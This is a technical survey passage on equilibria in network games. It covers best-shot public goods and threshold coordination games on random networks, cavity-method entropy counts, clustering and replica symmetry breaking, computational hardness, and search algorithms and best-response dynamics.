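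Behrens and colleagues also find that almost all large random regular networks with K = 3 can be divided into two groups that meet this condition, and that the two groups are usually nearly equal in size. They cite an earlier proof that every sufficiently large network with three neighbours per player can be divided this way.

For K = 4 and θ = 0.35, a player at 1 needs two of its four neighbours at 1, but a player at 0 needs three at 0. Loops are still enough to sustain action 1, so there are equilibria at very low densities. The most common density is about 0.28, where the entropy is 0.18. Above about 0.67 the entropy is negative, and the only remaining equilibrium is everyone playing 1.

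The gap exists because a small minority cannot sustain action 0. If each player in a group of n has at least three neighbours within the group, the group contains at least 1.5n links. In a locally tree-like network, a small group has at most about as many links as players. The players at 0 must therefore make up a substantial part of the population, at least about a third according to the cavity calculation. Requiring three partners per contributor created a similar critical mass in the repeated public goods game.

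The upper part of the K = 4 curve is less certain than the rest. Above a density of about 0.34, any tilt that favours these equilibria gives even more weight to the all-1 equilibrium. Dall'Asta still follows the solution beyond this point, but finds strong correlations near the upper end of the curve, where replica symmetry may fail. On finite networks, Dall'Asta finds only the all-1 equilibrium beyond the predicted end of the curve.

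When all players share the same threshold θ, the equilibria depend only on how many neighbours must play 1 for a player to do so too. For K = 4, every θ above 1/4 and up to 1/2 gives the same equilibria. Between 1/2 and 3/4, a player needs three neighbours playing 1 and the two actions swap roles, so the isolated equilibrium is the one where everyone plays 0.

Almost all of these equilibria depend on players knowing what their own neighbours do. In the model where players know only their degree, there are three symmetric equilibria when all players have the same threshold θ: everyone plays 0, everyone plays 1, or players randomise so that a neighbour plays 1 with probability θ.

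### When thresholds vary

Dall'Asta also draws each player's threshold from a normal distribution. Some players' thresholds then fall below 0 or above 1, which makes those players stubborn. Profiles near the two extremes stop being equilibria, so the range of possible densities narrows as thresholds become more varied.

For K = 3, the range narrows gradually and has no gaps. For K = 4, equilibria at low and medium densities coexist with a separate equilibrium near full coordination as long as thresholds vary little. If the average threshold is fairly low, the low-density equilibria disappear together once the variation exceeds a critical amount, leaving a single range of equilibria at high densities.

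With K = 4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest equilibrium disappears abruptly when the average threshold falls to about 0.3. About 5% of players take action 1 in this equilibrium just before it disappears, and almost everyone does just afterward.

The cascade condition does not predict this transition exactly. At an average threshold of 0.3, a player switches after one neighbour does with probability F(1/4) ≈ 0.31, so R = 3 × 0.31 ≈ 0.93, still below 1. But about one player in 700 has a threshold of 0 or less and plays 1 from the start. These players start many small cascades, which merge and spread further. Dall'Asta accounts for them with a correction by Gleeson and Cahalane, which expands the message equation to second order in h.

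The range of densities also depends on players having few neighbours. If all players are linked to each other, they all see nearly the same fraction of others playing 1. The density in a large population must then satisfy ρ = F(ρ), which typically has only a few solutions. On a sparse network, the fraction of neighbours playing 1 varies between players even when the overall density is fixed, so different parts of the network can settle on different actions.

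### Equilibria on both sides of the cascade condition

On regular networks with a common threshold, the cascade condition separates the case with only two equilibria from the case with exponentially many. Even there, it does not describe the equilibria themselves. R is 0 for both K = 3 with θ = 0.4 and K = 4 with θ = 0.35, but equilibria cover every density in one case and leave a wide range of densities empty in the other.

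On Erdős–Rényi networks, large numbers of equilibria with few players at 1 exist on both sides of the boundary of the cascade region, so the condition does not mark where the other equilibria appear. Dall'Asta calculated entropy curves for z = 5 with thresholds from 0.16 to 0.22, and for θ = 0.18 with average degrees from 1.5 to 6. Both ranges cross the boundary, but the curves change only gradually.

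Small groups of players can explain how these equilibria survive when cascades are possible. With z = 5 and θ = 0.18, consider two linked players who each have at most five neighbours, and whose other neighbours all have at least six. If only the two players take action 1, each has enough support from the other to stay there. Their other neighbours have at most one in six of their neighbours at 1, which is below the threshold, so they stay at 0.

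A network of a million players has about 22,000 such pairs on average. Pairs that are far enough apart can play 0 or 1 independently, which is enough to produce exponentially many equilibria. With θ = 0.22, outside the cascade region, the neighbour counts of five and six become four and five. R falls from 1.33 to 0.62, while the number of pairs only doubles, to about 44,000.

These pairs are surrounded by players with too many neighbours for a single neighbour playing 1 to make them switch. Regular networks with thresholds of at most 1/K have no such players, so no small group can play 1 without the action spreading to everyone. For Erdős–Rényi networks, Dall'Asta finds that the players who play 1 in low-density equilibria tend to have few neighbours, particularly in the cascade region, where one high-degree player playing 1 could easily set off a cascade.

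The cascade condition concerns whether a small disturbance of the all-0 equilibrium spreads. If R is above 1, many players can each start a cascade on their own. Low-density equilibria are similarly fragile, because a small change elsewhere in the network can reach the pivotal players. If R is below 1, small disturbances usually die out, so players can remain at any of exponentially many equilibria in which few take action 1, even though no one would be worse off if everyone took it.

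## Clusters of equilibria and the difficulty of finding one

The entropy curves for both games depend on replica symmetry, the assumption that the equilibria form one connected group. This assumption can fail near the ends of the curves, where the equilibria may split into many groups that lie far apart. The count then needs correcting, and the equilibria at those densities are often hard to find.

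### Messages that average over groups

Suppose that player i has two neighbours, A and B, besides the neighbour who will receive i's message, and that the equilibria form two groups of equal size. A and B both contribute in every equilibrium of one group, and neither contributes in the other, so the probability that neither contributes is 1/2. Belief propagation multiplies the separate probabilities of 1/2 for A and B and gets 1/4. It also assigns a probability of 1/2 to exactly one of them contributing, which never happens. Using separate messages for each group would avoid both errors.

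Such a group is called a cluster. Moving from one cluster to another requires a positive fraction of all players to change their actions at once.

There may be exponentially many clusters. A cluster has internal entropy s if it contains about exp(Ns) equilibria. There are about exp(NΣ(s)) such clusters, where physicists call the growth rate Σ the complexity, so together they contain about exp(N[Σ(s) + s]) equilibria.

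Clusters of the most common size need not contain most of the equilibria. Suppose a game with 1,000 players has exp(30) clusters of exp(50) equilibria each and exp(10) clusters of exp(80) equilibria each. Almost all the clusters are small, but the small clusters contain only exp(80) equilibria in total, while the large ones contain exp(90). The probability that a randomly chosen equilibrium is in a small cluster is about 1 in 22,000.

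### The one-step equations

Ramezanpour and colleagues assume that each cluster has its own solution of the belief propagation equations. A link then has a different message in each cluster, and the calculation follows the distribution of these messages, P_{i→j}(η). To choose which clusters count most, it weights each one by its number of equilibria raised to a power y, the Parisi parameter. The sum of these weights grows as

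exp(N × maximum over s of [Σ(s) + ys]).

At y = 0 every cluster counts equally, and at y = 1 every equilibrium does.

Population dynamics can solve for this distribution on a random regular network. The procedure is the same as before, except that a new message enters the population with a probability proportional to (z_{i→j})^y, where z_{i→j} is the normalising constant in the cavity equation. This constant measures how much the player at the end of the branch adds to the number of equilibria in a cluster, so the rule gives larger clusters the right weight. These are the equations of one-step replica symmetry breaking, where "one step" means a single level of grouping. In full replica symmetry breaking, the clusters form groups, which form larger groups, and so on.

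If the complexity at y = 1 is zero, one cluster contains almost all the equilibria, and if it is positive, a typical equilibrium belongs to one of exponentially many clusters. Belief propagation still gives the correct total number of equilibria in the second case, because it counts those in all the clusters together. Physicists call the point where these clusters appear the dynamical transition.

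A negative complexity means that the clusters with the most weight in the calculation do not exist on a typical network, because their expected number shrinks exponentially with N. Belief propagation includes them, so it overestimates the entropy. The correction lowers y until the complexity is zero. A few clusters then contain almost all the equilibria. Physicists call this condensation.

### The stability test

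Checking whether small changes to the messages die out takes less computation. A matrix of derivatives describes how a small change to one incoming message affects the outgoing message. If Λ is the eigenvalue of this matrix with the largest magnitude, then the effect after d links is about |Λ|^d times the size of the original change.

On a random regular network, about (K − 1)^d messages from d links away reach a given player. If small changes to them have random signs, their squares add up, so the squared total effect is proportional to (K − 1)^d |Λ|^(2d). It shrinks with distance if

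(K − 1)|Λ|² < 1.

For the best-shot game with K = 3 and no tilt, |Λ| is about 0.44 and the left-hand side is 0.38. The left-hand side increases with the density of contributors, and Dall'Asta and colleagues find that it passes 1 at a density of 0.425, where |Λ| is about 0.71. Beyond this density, the messages on individual networks keep changing, even with damping. The corresponding density is 0.381 for K = 4 and 0.258 for K = 10.

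If the solution fails the test, replica symmetry does not hold. Replica symmetry can also fail when the solution passes, because the test covers only small changes around that solution, and clusters whose messages differ greatly from it can appear while it remains stable. A need for damping is not evidence of clusters either. For K = 7 and above, belief propagation at the lowest densities converges only with damping, although the solution passes the test.

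### Clusters in the best-shot game

Dall'Asta and colleagues solved the one-step equations for K = 3 with a population of 100,000 messages. The entropy curve behaves differently at its two ends.

At low densities, belief propagation passes the stability test all the way down to the minimum density. But the complexity at y = 1 is positive in a small interval just above that minimum, so the equilibria there form exponentially many clusters, although the entropy does not need correcting. The exact boundaries of the interval are uncertain because the statistical errors were large and shrank only slowly with bigger populations.

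At high densities, the complexity at y = 1 is zero until belief propagation becomes unstable and negative afterwards, so condensation occurs without an earlier range with exponentially many clusters. Dall'Asta and colleagues found the same pattern for K = 4 and K = 5.

Condensation lowers the maximum density of contributors. The best-shot equilibrium with the most contributors is the largest independent set, since a largest independent set is always maximal. *Improved replica bounds for the independence ratio of random regular graphs* (2022) recalls a proof by Lelarge and Oulamara that the one-step formula gives an upper bound on the density of this set for every degree of at least 3. For K = 3 the bound is 0.4509, so the belief propagation limit of 0.458 is too high, and almost every large network has no equilibria with densities between the two values.

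The one-step picture is probably still too simple at this end for small K. *Maximum independent sets on random regular graphs* (2013) proves that the one-step formula gives the correct maximum when the degree is large enough, but notes that physicists expect full replica symmetry breaking at low degrees. Researchers believe the formula is exact from about K = 20.

How clusters form also depends on the degree, at least for independent sets that need not be maximal. According to *Statistical physics and approximate message-passing algorithms for sparse linear estimation problems* (2015), the sets split up gradually as density rises on networks of low degree, but at high degree they break suddenly into exponentially many separate clusters at half the maximum density. *On independent sets in random graphs* (2010) proves where this sudden break occurs on random networks with a large average degree.

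### Why survey propagation fails here

Survey propagation, a simplified form of the one-step equations, has worked well on other constraint satisfaction problems. It counts every cluster equally (y = 0) and takes the tilt λ to plus or minus infinity. Each message then records only whether a player's situation is frozen, meaning the same throughout a cluster, and survey propagation tracks the probabilities of the possible frozen states.

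When degrees are bounded, best-shot equilibria have no frozen players, because a small local rearrangement can change any player's action and still give an equilibrium in the same cluster. The clusters with frozen players that survey propagation looks for therefore cannot exist in this case.

Dall'Asta and colleagues find numerically that the complexity from survey propagation is slightly higher than the belief propagation entropy at both ends of the curve. This would mean more clusters than equilibria, which is impossible because every cluster contains at least one equilibrium. At low densities, stability tests of the survey propagation equations do not reveal the error.

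### Equilibria with a high total payoff

Clusters can also appear when one looks for equilibria that are good for the population. Ramezanpour and colleagues study this in random games with a planted equilibrium by giving each equilibrium the weight

exp(β × total payoff).

At β = 0 all equilibria count equally, and large values of β select those with the highest total payoff.

On a network of 100,000 players with K = 3, belief propagation converges when β is small but not when β exceeds a critical value. The complexity at y = 1 is zero below the transition and negative above it, as on the high-density side of the best-shot game. Above the transition, a few clusters contain almost all the equilibria with such high payoffs.

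The critical β is positive at every tolerance ε tested, including zero. A typical equilibrium of these games is therefore easy to find, while the best ones lie in the region where belief propagation fails. Allowing players to tolerate small losses lowers the total payoff among typical profiles, because players no longer always play their best responses. When β is large, it raises the total, because there are more profiles to choose from.

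### Difficulty in the worst case

These results concern typical networks. Complexity theory asks instead how long a method might take on the hardest ones.

Deciding whether a network game has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete. In the best-shot game, an equilibrium is easy to find, but finding one with the fewest or the most contributors is NP-hard. Dall'Asta and colleagues add that on general networks, under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can guarantee an equilibrium whose number of contributors is within a constant factor of the maximum. This result depends on some players having many neighbours. If everyone has three neighbours, between a quarter and a half of the players contribute in any equilibrium, so no equilibrium has more than twice as many contributors as another.

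A small change to the best-shot game makes it hard to decide whether an equilibrium exists. *Computing Equilibria in Binary Networked Public Goods Games* adds one player who is a neighbour of everyone else and contributes only if at least one but fewer than k of the others do. If this player contributed, all the others would free ride, and it would then want to stop. So in any equilibrium it free rides, which requires at least k of the others to contribute. An equilibrium therefore exists exactly when the original network has an independent set of k players, and deciding whether such a set exists is a standard NP-complete problem.

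A mixed equilibrium always exists, so the difficulty is only in finding it. Finding one in a network game belongs to PPAD, a class of search problems whose solutions must exist by an argument similar to the one behind Nash's theorem. It is also PPAD-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in the class, and no fast method is known for these. Lampis and Lu note that the problem is hard even on networks that are close to a single line of players.

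Finding an equilibrium remains hard even if an approximate one is enough. An earlier result concerns two-action games in which each player has at most three neighbours and payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In these games, it is PPAD-hard to find a mixed profile in which no player can gain more than 1/20 by changing strategy. Hajiaghayi and Shin (2026), in *Settling the Time and Structural Complexity of Bertrand Networks*, use this result to prove that finding an equilibrium to within a small constant error is PPAD-complete in a network of sellers who compete on price, with at most five neighbours each.

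One could also allow a small share of players to be dissatisfied by any amount. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein's PCP-for-PPAD conjecture states that the problem remains hard if this share is small enough. In October 2026 OpenAI released a manuscript, generated with one of its models, that presents a proof of a strong version of the conjecture, in which other PPAD problems can be translated into the relaxed problem without becoming much larger. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos mention the manuscript in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) but still treat the conjecture as open. If the conjecture holds and PPAD-complete problems take nearly exponential time, then the relaxed problem does too, even with two actions and three neighbours per player (*The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, 2026).

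The allowed share would have to be small, because Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos give a fast algorithm that satisfies about three quarters of the players. It works when each player's payoff depends on at most two others, even if one player influences another without being influenced in return. The algorithm removes about a quarter of the players so that the rest fall into small groups with no loops of influence between them. It then solves the groups one after another by exhaustive search, so only the removed players can end up dissatisfied.

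Their methods also improve approximations for best-shot games with one-way influence, which may have no pure equilibrium. For example, on a ring of three players where each benefits only from the player before, contributors and free riders would have to alternate, which is impossible with an odd number of players. When the cost of contributing is half the benefit and each player depends on at most two others, the fast algorithm finds a mixed profile in which nobody can gain more than about 0.058 of the benefit by changing strategy. The simple method they compare it with guarantees a bound of only 0.25.

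Equilibria can be easier to find on random networks that are dense enough. Yau (2021), in *Approximating Nash Equilibrium in Random Graphical Games*, considers games in which a player's payoff is a sum over links and no single neighbour matters much. If the average degree is at least a large multiple of (ln N)³, an approximate mixed equilibrium can be found far faster than in exponential time, because the effects of many neighbours average out. This result does not cover networks with a fixed number of neighbours.

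### Exact search on trees

On a tree, two passes are enough to find a pure equilibrium or show that there is none. *Computing Equilibria in Binary Networked Public Goods Games* describes such a method, based on the tree algorithm of Kearns and colleagues. The first pass sends tables of compatible actions inwards. The last player to receive them chooses an action, and the second pass carries the choices back outwards.

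On the chain of five best-shot players, suppose that player 5 chooses last and free rides. Player 4 must then contribute, so player 3 must free ride. Under the tables, player 2 can take either action. If player 2 contributes, player 1 free rides, which gives the equilibrium with contributors 2 and 4.

The method also works on networks that resemble trees, but its running time grows exponentially with treewidth, which measures how far a network is from being a tree and equals 1 for a tree. Lampis and Lu reduce the running time from about α^((Δ+1)w) to α^(⌊2Δ/3 + 1⌋w), where α is the number of actions, Δ is the largest degree, w is the treewidth and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With two actions and a largest degree of three, this reduces it from about 2^(4w) to 2^(3w).

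They also show that a faster algorithm from 2015, which researchers had accepted as the best available, is wrong. The algorithm was supposed to remove Δ from the exponent, which would contradict a standard assumption in complexity theory. None of these methods is practical on large random regular networks with K ≥ 3, because the treewidth of these networks grows in proportion to N.

A later extension of the tree algorithm passes tables around networks with loops. It can start with tables that allow every pair of actions and repeatedly delete the pairs that have lost their support. The tables can only shrink, so the process must stop, but the remaining pairs may not fit together into an equilibrium.

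In the best-shot game, the tables give almost no guidance. On a random regular network, they rule out two neighbours both contributing but always allow the other three pairs of actions. The process stops after one round without determining who should contribute. Belief propagation gives more guidance because it also estimates how often each pair occurs.

### Search on large random networks

Belief propagation decimation turns these estimates into a single equilibrium:

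1. Choose a tilt λ that favours the desired density, and run belief propagation.
2. Find the player whose probability of contributing is closest to 0 or 1, and fix its more likely action.
3. Simplify the conditions of its neighbours, and run belief propagation again.
4. Repeat until every player has an action or the conditions contradict each other.

If players' actions are fixed permanently, an early mistake can make the remaining conditions impossible to satisfy. Reinforced belief propagation instead multiplies each message from player i by π_i(x_i)^r, where π_i(x_i) is the current estimate of the probability that i takes action x_i. The strength r starts at zero and rises slowly, which makes each player's more probable actions even more probable until all the players settle on definite actions. Every update uses only information from neighbours, so no central planner is needed.

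Ramezanpour and colleagues tested reinforced belief propagation on games with random payoffs. When the tolerance is high enough for belief propagation to converge, it easily finds an approximate equilibrium. If dissatisfied players instead switch one at a time, play does not settle. Both methods can find equilibria in the best-shot game with an extra payoff for acting like the majority. If the extra payoff rewards acting like the minority, one-at-a-time switching does not find one.

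Monte Carlo methods search by making random changes. Dall'Asta and colleagues compare three of them for the best-shot game. One keeps the number of contributors fixed and swaps the actions of a contributor and a free rider. Another is the simulation they used to estimate the entropy, which penalizes departures from the target density. Both pass through profiles that are not equilibria and gradually become less likely to accept violations.

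The third version, rearrangement Monte Carlo, moves directly between equilibria. It switches one player, lets nearby players respond, and accepts or rejects the new equilibrium according to its number of contributors. Since rearrangements connect all equilibria, this method could in principle reach any of them.

The table gives the lowest and highest densities of contributors that each method reached, together with the belief propagation limits:

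| | Lowest, K = 3 | Highest, K = 3 | Lowest, K = 10 | Highest, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief propagation limit | 0.264 | 0.458 | 0.127 | 0.287 |
| Belief propagation decimation | 0.267 | 0.449 | 0.134 | 0.274 |
| Rearrangement Monte Carlo | 0.269 | 0.449 | 0.138 | 0.278 |
| Monte Carlo, fixed number | 0.271 | 0.449 | 0.138 | 0.278 |
| Monte Carlo, penalty | 0.275 | 0.449 | 0.140 | 0.278 |

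The decimation results are for networks of 10,000 players and the Monte Carlo results are for networks of 1,000, so small differences between their results may be partly due to the difference in network size.

For K = 3, decimation finds equilibria that cost about 1% more than the predicted minimum, while a typical equilibrium costs 33% more. For K = 10, the figures are about 6% and 54%. Fast algorithms can therefore achieve most of the possible cost reduction, although finding the lowest-cost equilibrium may be hard.

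For K = 3, all four methods stop at a density of 0.449 on the high-density side. Dall'Asta and colleagues saw a clear gap between this value and the predicted limit of 0.458. Most of that gap arises because the predicted limit is too high, since the proven upper bound of 0.4509 is less than half a percent above the density the algorithms reached.

Clusters do not fully explain where the algorithms stop. Near the minimum density, the equilibria form many clusters but have no frozen players, and Dall'Asta and colleagues suggest that this could keep the search easy on average. They also point to a simpler obstacle, which is that rearrangement Monte Carlo at a very strong tilt rejects almost every step that adds a contributor. It can therefore get stuck even when temporarily adding one would lead to a nearby equilibrium with fewer contributors.

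### Stable equilibria are harder to find than cheap ones

Even advanced message-passing algorithms have extreme difficulty finding equilibria that are stable in Bramoullé and Kranton's sense, meaning that every free rider has at least two contributing neighbours. Pin attributes this to how these equilibria are arranged among the possible profiles.

Dall'Asta and colleagues find that the peak of the entropy curve for stable equilibria rises with the degree, whereas the peak for all best-shot equilibria falls, so a shortage of stable equilibria is not the reason.

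Under the stricter condition, the local repairs that make ordinary equilibria easy to find no longer work. When a free rider starts contributing and its contributing neighbours stop, some players two links away may be left with exactly one contributing neighbour. They cannot remain free riders with only one, but they cannot start contributing either, because they would then be next to a contributor. Someone else must change first, which may cause the same problem further away.

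### Tree search and learned search

The cavity method describes large random networks, but a planner may face a small network whose players have different costs. In *Solving Graph-based Public Good Games with Tree Search and Imitation Learning*, Darvariu, Hailes and Musolesi (2021) build best-shot equilibria one contributor at a time. Each step adds a player who is neither a contributor nor a neighbour of one, so every attempt ends in an equilibrium.

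To choose each contributor, they use Monte Carlo tree search. The search completes the set of contributors many times in partly random ways, tries choices more often if they led to good results, and finally picks the one it has tried most. They then train a neural network to imitate these choices, so that it can select contributors on new networks without a search.

They tested networks of 15 to 100 players, in which the good is worth 1 to everyone. The table shows the average payoff per player on Erdős–Rényi networks that contain 20% of all possible links:

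| Method | Every cost is 1/2 | Costs vary between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best responses from a random start | 0.866 | 0.867 |
| Best-connected players first | 0.889 | 0.890 |
| Simulated annealing with rearrangements | 0.903 | 0.903 |
| Tree search | 0.910 | 0.940 |
| Neural network trained on tree search | 0.908 | 0.935 |

When every cost is 1/2, the average payoff is 1 − ρ/2. Best responses therefore leave about 27% of the players contributing, simulated annealing 19% and tree search 18%. Tree search has a larger advantage when costs vary, because it can take account of who contributes as well as how many do, while simulated annealing only reduces the number of contributors. Even choosing the players with the lowest costs first gives an average payoff of 0.912, which is better than annealing.

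The neural network achieves at least 99.5% of the tree search's performance and is about 1,000 times faster on the largest networks. On networks of 15 players, tree search nearly matches an exhaustive search. The tests used networks of at most 100 players, so they do not show whether either method could get closer than decimation to the limits for large random networks.

*Mapping Game Theory to Quantum Systems* (2025) proposes using quantum hardware for the search, with neutral atoms representing players. An excited atom prevents nearby atoms from becoming excited, so the excited atoms form an independent set, and the method looks for the largest one. When all players have the same costs, the largest independent set is the best-shot equilibrium with the highest total cost. Finding such a set is more useful in Bramoullé and Kranton's game with continuous effort, where any connected range of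 equilibria that contains a largest independent set is stable.

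## Which equilibria players reach

The cavity method counts every equilibrium once, but players who adjust their actions over time reach some equilibria far more often than others. The most numerous kind of equilibrium may therefore not be the kind that occurs. Dall'Asta and colleagues note that physicists face the same objection when they count the jammed states of a material, because a count does not account for each state's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the process ends in that state.

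Best-response dynamics is the simplest process to compare with the count. Players take turns in random order, and each switches to a best response if it is not already playing one.

### Best responses in the best-shot game

If nobody contributes at first, the players reach an equilibrium after one turn each, as in the earlier argument that an equilibrium always exists. This gives the same result as a greedy algorithm that repeatedly picks a random undecided player, makes it a contributor and lets its neighbours free ride.

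The earlier chain of five players shows how this differs from equal weighting. Working through all the orders of play gives the following probabilities:

| Contributors | Weight in the count | Probability under best response |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 and 5 | 1/4 | 7/15 |
| 2 and 4 | 1/4 | 3/15 |
| 1 and 4 | 1/4 | 2.5/15 |
| 2 and 5 | 1/4 | 2.5/15 |

The equilibrium with three contributors occurs almost twice as often as it would if all equilibria were equally likely, because more first moves can lead to it. It is certain if player 3 moves first and possible if player 1 or 5 does. The average number of contributors is 2.47, compared with 2.25 under equal weighting.

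On a large random regular network, a differential equation describes the same process. Let t be the number of contributors so far and y the number of undecided players, both divided by N. Each new contributor reduces the number of undecided players by one and has K links. Each of these links leads to an undecided player with probability y/(1 − 2t), because every earlier contributor has used up K link ends of its own and K of its neighbours'. This gives

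dy/dt = −1 − Ky/(1 − 2t).

Starting from y = 1, the undecided players run out when the density of contributors reaches

ρ = 1/2 − (1/2)(K − 1)^(2/(2−K)).

For K = 3 this is 3/8, or 0.375. The most numerous equilibria have a density of 0.352. A third figure comes from a mean-field equation, which treats the actions of a player and its neighbours as independent. A player then has no contributing neighbour with probability (1 − ρ)^K, and the density settles where

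ρ = (1 − ρ)^K.

The three figures keep the same order at other degrees:

| Degree K | Mean-field density | Most numerous equilibria | Best response from all 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.318 | 0.352 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.276 | 0.311 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.245 | 0.281 | 0.302 |
| 10 | 0.165 | 0.196 | 0.211 |

The mean-field figure is too low because it does not describe an equilibrium. The mean-field equation treats players' choices as independent, but in an equilibrium all of a contributor's neighbours free ride. If players with K = 3 contributed independently with probability 0.318, only about 57% of them would be playing a best response. In an equilibrium, the contributors are exactly the players without a contributing neighbour. At a density of 0.352, 35% of players are therefore in that position, whereas independent choices would leave only 27% there.

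The other two figures both describe equilibria but weight them differently. For K = 3, the count gives a density about 6% below the one best response reaches. In a network of 1,000 players, only about one equilibrium in a million has 375 or more contributors, yet best response typically ends at one of these. Dall'Asta and colleagues show that the probability of best response reaching a density clearly different from its typical one shrinks exponentially with N.

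By contrast, Dall'Asta and colleagues find that simulated annealing (the Monte Carlo search that gradually stops accepting violations), run without a target density, ends near the peak of the entropy curve, where equilibria are most numerous. Weighting all equilibria equally therefore describes a slow search guided by the total number of violations better than it describes players who follow their own interests.

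The starting profile seems to have little effect on the final density. Dall'Asta and colleagues also let players start with random actions, and the density ended up almost the same whatever share contributed at first. From some starts, players need more than one turn each to reach equilibrium, although the paper states that one is always enough. If all three players in a chain contribute at first and take their turns from left to right, the first two stop and the third continues. The first player then has no contributing neighbour and needs another turn.

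Simultaneous moves can prevent convergence. Two linked best-shot players who both start at 0 and always move together switch to 1, back to 0, and so on forever. In the game with continuous effort, Bervoets and Faure find that the same equilibria are stable whether players move in turn or all adjust gradually, but the stable equilibria may differ if they all jump at once.

### How long convergence takes

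When effort is continuous, players approach an equilibrium but don't reach it exactly in finite time. *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks* (Misiak and Dziubiński, 2026) studies how quickly players approach equilibrium in the game of partial substitutes described earlier, where δ is the weight of a neighbour's effort. One randomly chosen player moves at a time, and N moves make up a round.

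Near a stable equilibrium, the distance from it shrinks in each round by a factor of about

exp(−(1 − δ|λ_min|)),

where λ_min is the lowest eigenvalue of the network formed by the active players, those who make some effort. On a ring of four players, λ_min is −2. Reducing the distance a millionfold takes about 23 rounds at δ = 0.2, 140 at δ = 0.45 and 690 at δ = 0.49. Convergence becomes arbitrarily slow as δ approaches 1/2. If two opposite players do slightly too much, their neighbours respond by doing almost equally too little, which in turn gives the first two almost no reason to correct their efforts.

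The eigenvalues of the whole network do not determine the speed. A star with four leaves has the same eigenvalues as a ring of four players plus one unconnected player. Misiak and Dziubiński find that play slows down sharply near δ = 1/2 on the ring but not on the star. This is because the star's centre stops contributing once δ reaches 1/4. The active players are then the leaves, which have no links to one another.

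Play can also be slow because the set of active players changes late. A player may contribute nothing while its neighbours' efforts settle, until their total falls just below the level that kept it inactive. It then starts to contribute, and its neighbours adjust again. Misiak and Dziubiński call this a reshuffle and construct a network on which the active set can change arbitrarily many times.

When δ is above about 0.62, the active players in any stable equilibrium form separate groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else. Bervoets and Faure prove a similar condition for perfect substitutes. On a network without triangles, each group is a single player or a linked pair.

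More general limits come from distributed computing, which studies how quickly computers in a network can solve a problem by exchanging messages with their neighbours. In *Classifying Convergence Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games*, Hirvonen, Schmid and colleagues (2021) prove that best responses cannot find an equilibrium much faster than the best distributed algorithm. For games with bounded degrees, the problems of finding an equilibrium fall into two classes. The easy class contains those that an algorithm can solve in a number of rounds that hardly grows with N. For all others, best responses that start from identical actions need a number of rounds that grows at least like ln N. The best-shot game belongs to the easy class, since players who all start by not contributing reach an equilibrium after one turn each.

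### From partial to full coordination

In the threshold coordination game, the starting profile matters much more. Dall'Asta simulated best responses on random regular networks of 50,000 players with K = 4 and θ = 0.35, where a player chooses action 1 only if at least two neighbours do. Each player started at 1 with probability ρ₀. From low starting densities, play stopped at equilibria in which only some players took action 1. The final density rose with ρ₀ up to a critical value, above which it jumped to 1.

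A mean-field calculation misses the intermediate outcomes. If neighbours acted independently, a player would have at least two neighbours at 1 with probability

1 − (1 − ρ)^4 − 4ρ(1 − ρ)³.

This is below ρ when ρ is between 0 and 0.232, and above ρ when ρ is between 0.232 and 1. Everyone would therefore end up playing 0 if ρ starts below 0.232, and 1 if it starts above. But on an actual network, loops of players can keep playing 1, and larger groups can keep playing 0.

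The jump occurs at roughly the density where the tilted cavity count starts to weight the all-1 equilibrium more heavily than partial coordination. Dall'Asta has no firm explanation for this match, but suggests that actions in the remaining equilibria may be too strongly correlated for local adjustments to reach them. Players may therefore be unable to find an equilibrium at a given density even when one exists.

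A more successful approximation, the approximate master equation, groups players by their own action and by how many of their neighbours take action 1. For K = 4 this gives ten groups. Players change groups when they or a neighbour switch actions. The method tracks these changes over time, using an average rate for neighbours' switches that depends on the actions at both ends of the link. This keeps much of the correlation between neighbours' actions that a mean-field equation discards.

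Dall'Asta finds that the method predicts the outcome of best responses well, both for different values of ρ₀ and for different average thresholds when half the players start at 1. The method does not explain why play stops where it does. Dall'Asta hypothesizes that it stops at equilibria in which many players would switch if a single neighbour did. A separate calculation that singles out these players gives similarly accurate results.

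Bayesian equilibria, in which players know only their own degree and threshold and the distribution of others', do much worse. Dall'Asta finds that their densities seem unrelated to those that best responses reach, particularly when degrees and thresholds vary. Bayesian players respond to the average behaviour of possible neighbours, whereas best-response players respond to what their actual neighbours do. The Bayesian model could still be right for players who don't know what their neighbours do, but it is not a good approximation for players who do know.

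The effect of extra links depends on whether players need a fixed fraction or a fixed number of their neighbours at 1. On Erdős–Rényi networks with θ = 0.3, raising the average degree from 6 to 10 increases the number of players who must start at 1 to reach full coordination. If players instead need about the same number of neighbours at 1, so that θ falls to 0.18 as the degree rises to 10, full coordination becomes easier. Very unequal degrees make the outcome less predictable because they widen the range of starting densities that can lead to either partial or full coordination.

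### Choosing who starts

These results concern random choices of which players start at 1. *Minority Takeover in Majority Dynamics* instead looks for the smallest set of players who can start at 1 and have everyone at 1 after a fixed number of steps. At each step, all players simultaneously adopt the majority action among their neighbours, keeping their own action in a tie.

The researchers apply the cavity method to whole histories of actions. A message between two neighbours gives the probability of each pair of histories instead of each pair of actions. Over four points in time, each player has 2^4 = 16 possible histories, so a message has 16^2 = 256 entries. Each player's constraint requires every action in its history to follow from its own and its neighbours' previous actions. The entropy then counts successful starting profiles the same way it counted equilibria.

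For random regular networks, the calculation predicts that a well-placed minority can convert everyone within three steps when K is at least 4, and within two when K is at least 8. A reinforced form of belief propagation also found such minorities on actual networks, while simulated annealing found none. The belief propagation algorithm did not reach the smallest predicted minorities and stopped near the density at which successful starting profiles begin to form clusters. Where play ends therefore depends on the positions of the players at 1 as well as their density.

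### Noisy choices and the potential

Players who sometimes make mistakes can leave an equilibrium. In the logit rule, a player whose gain from action 1 is g chooses it with probability

1/(1 + exp(−βg)).

At β = 0 the player chooses each action with equal probability, and as β grows the choice approaches a best response. With K = 4 and θ = 0.35, a player whose neighbours all play 0 has g = −1.4 and takes action 1 with probability about 6% at β = 2 and about 0.1% at β = 5.

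In the long run, the probability of each profile is proportional to exp(βV), where V is the potential of the coordination game. This is because, with the other players' actions held fixed, a player's switch from 0 to 1 is exp(βg) times as likely as the reverse switch, and g is the change in V from switching to 1. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the profiles with the highest potential, which economists call stochastically stable.

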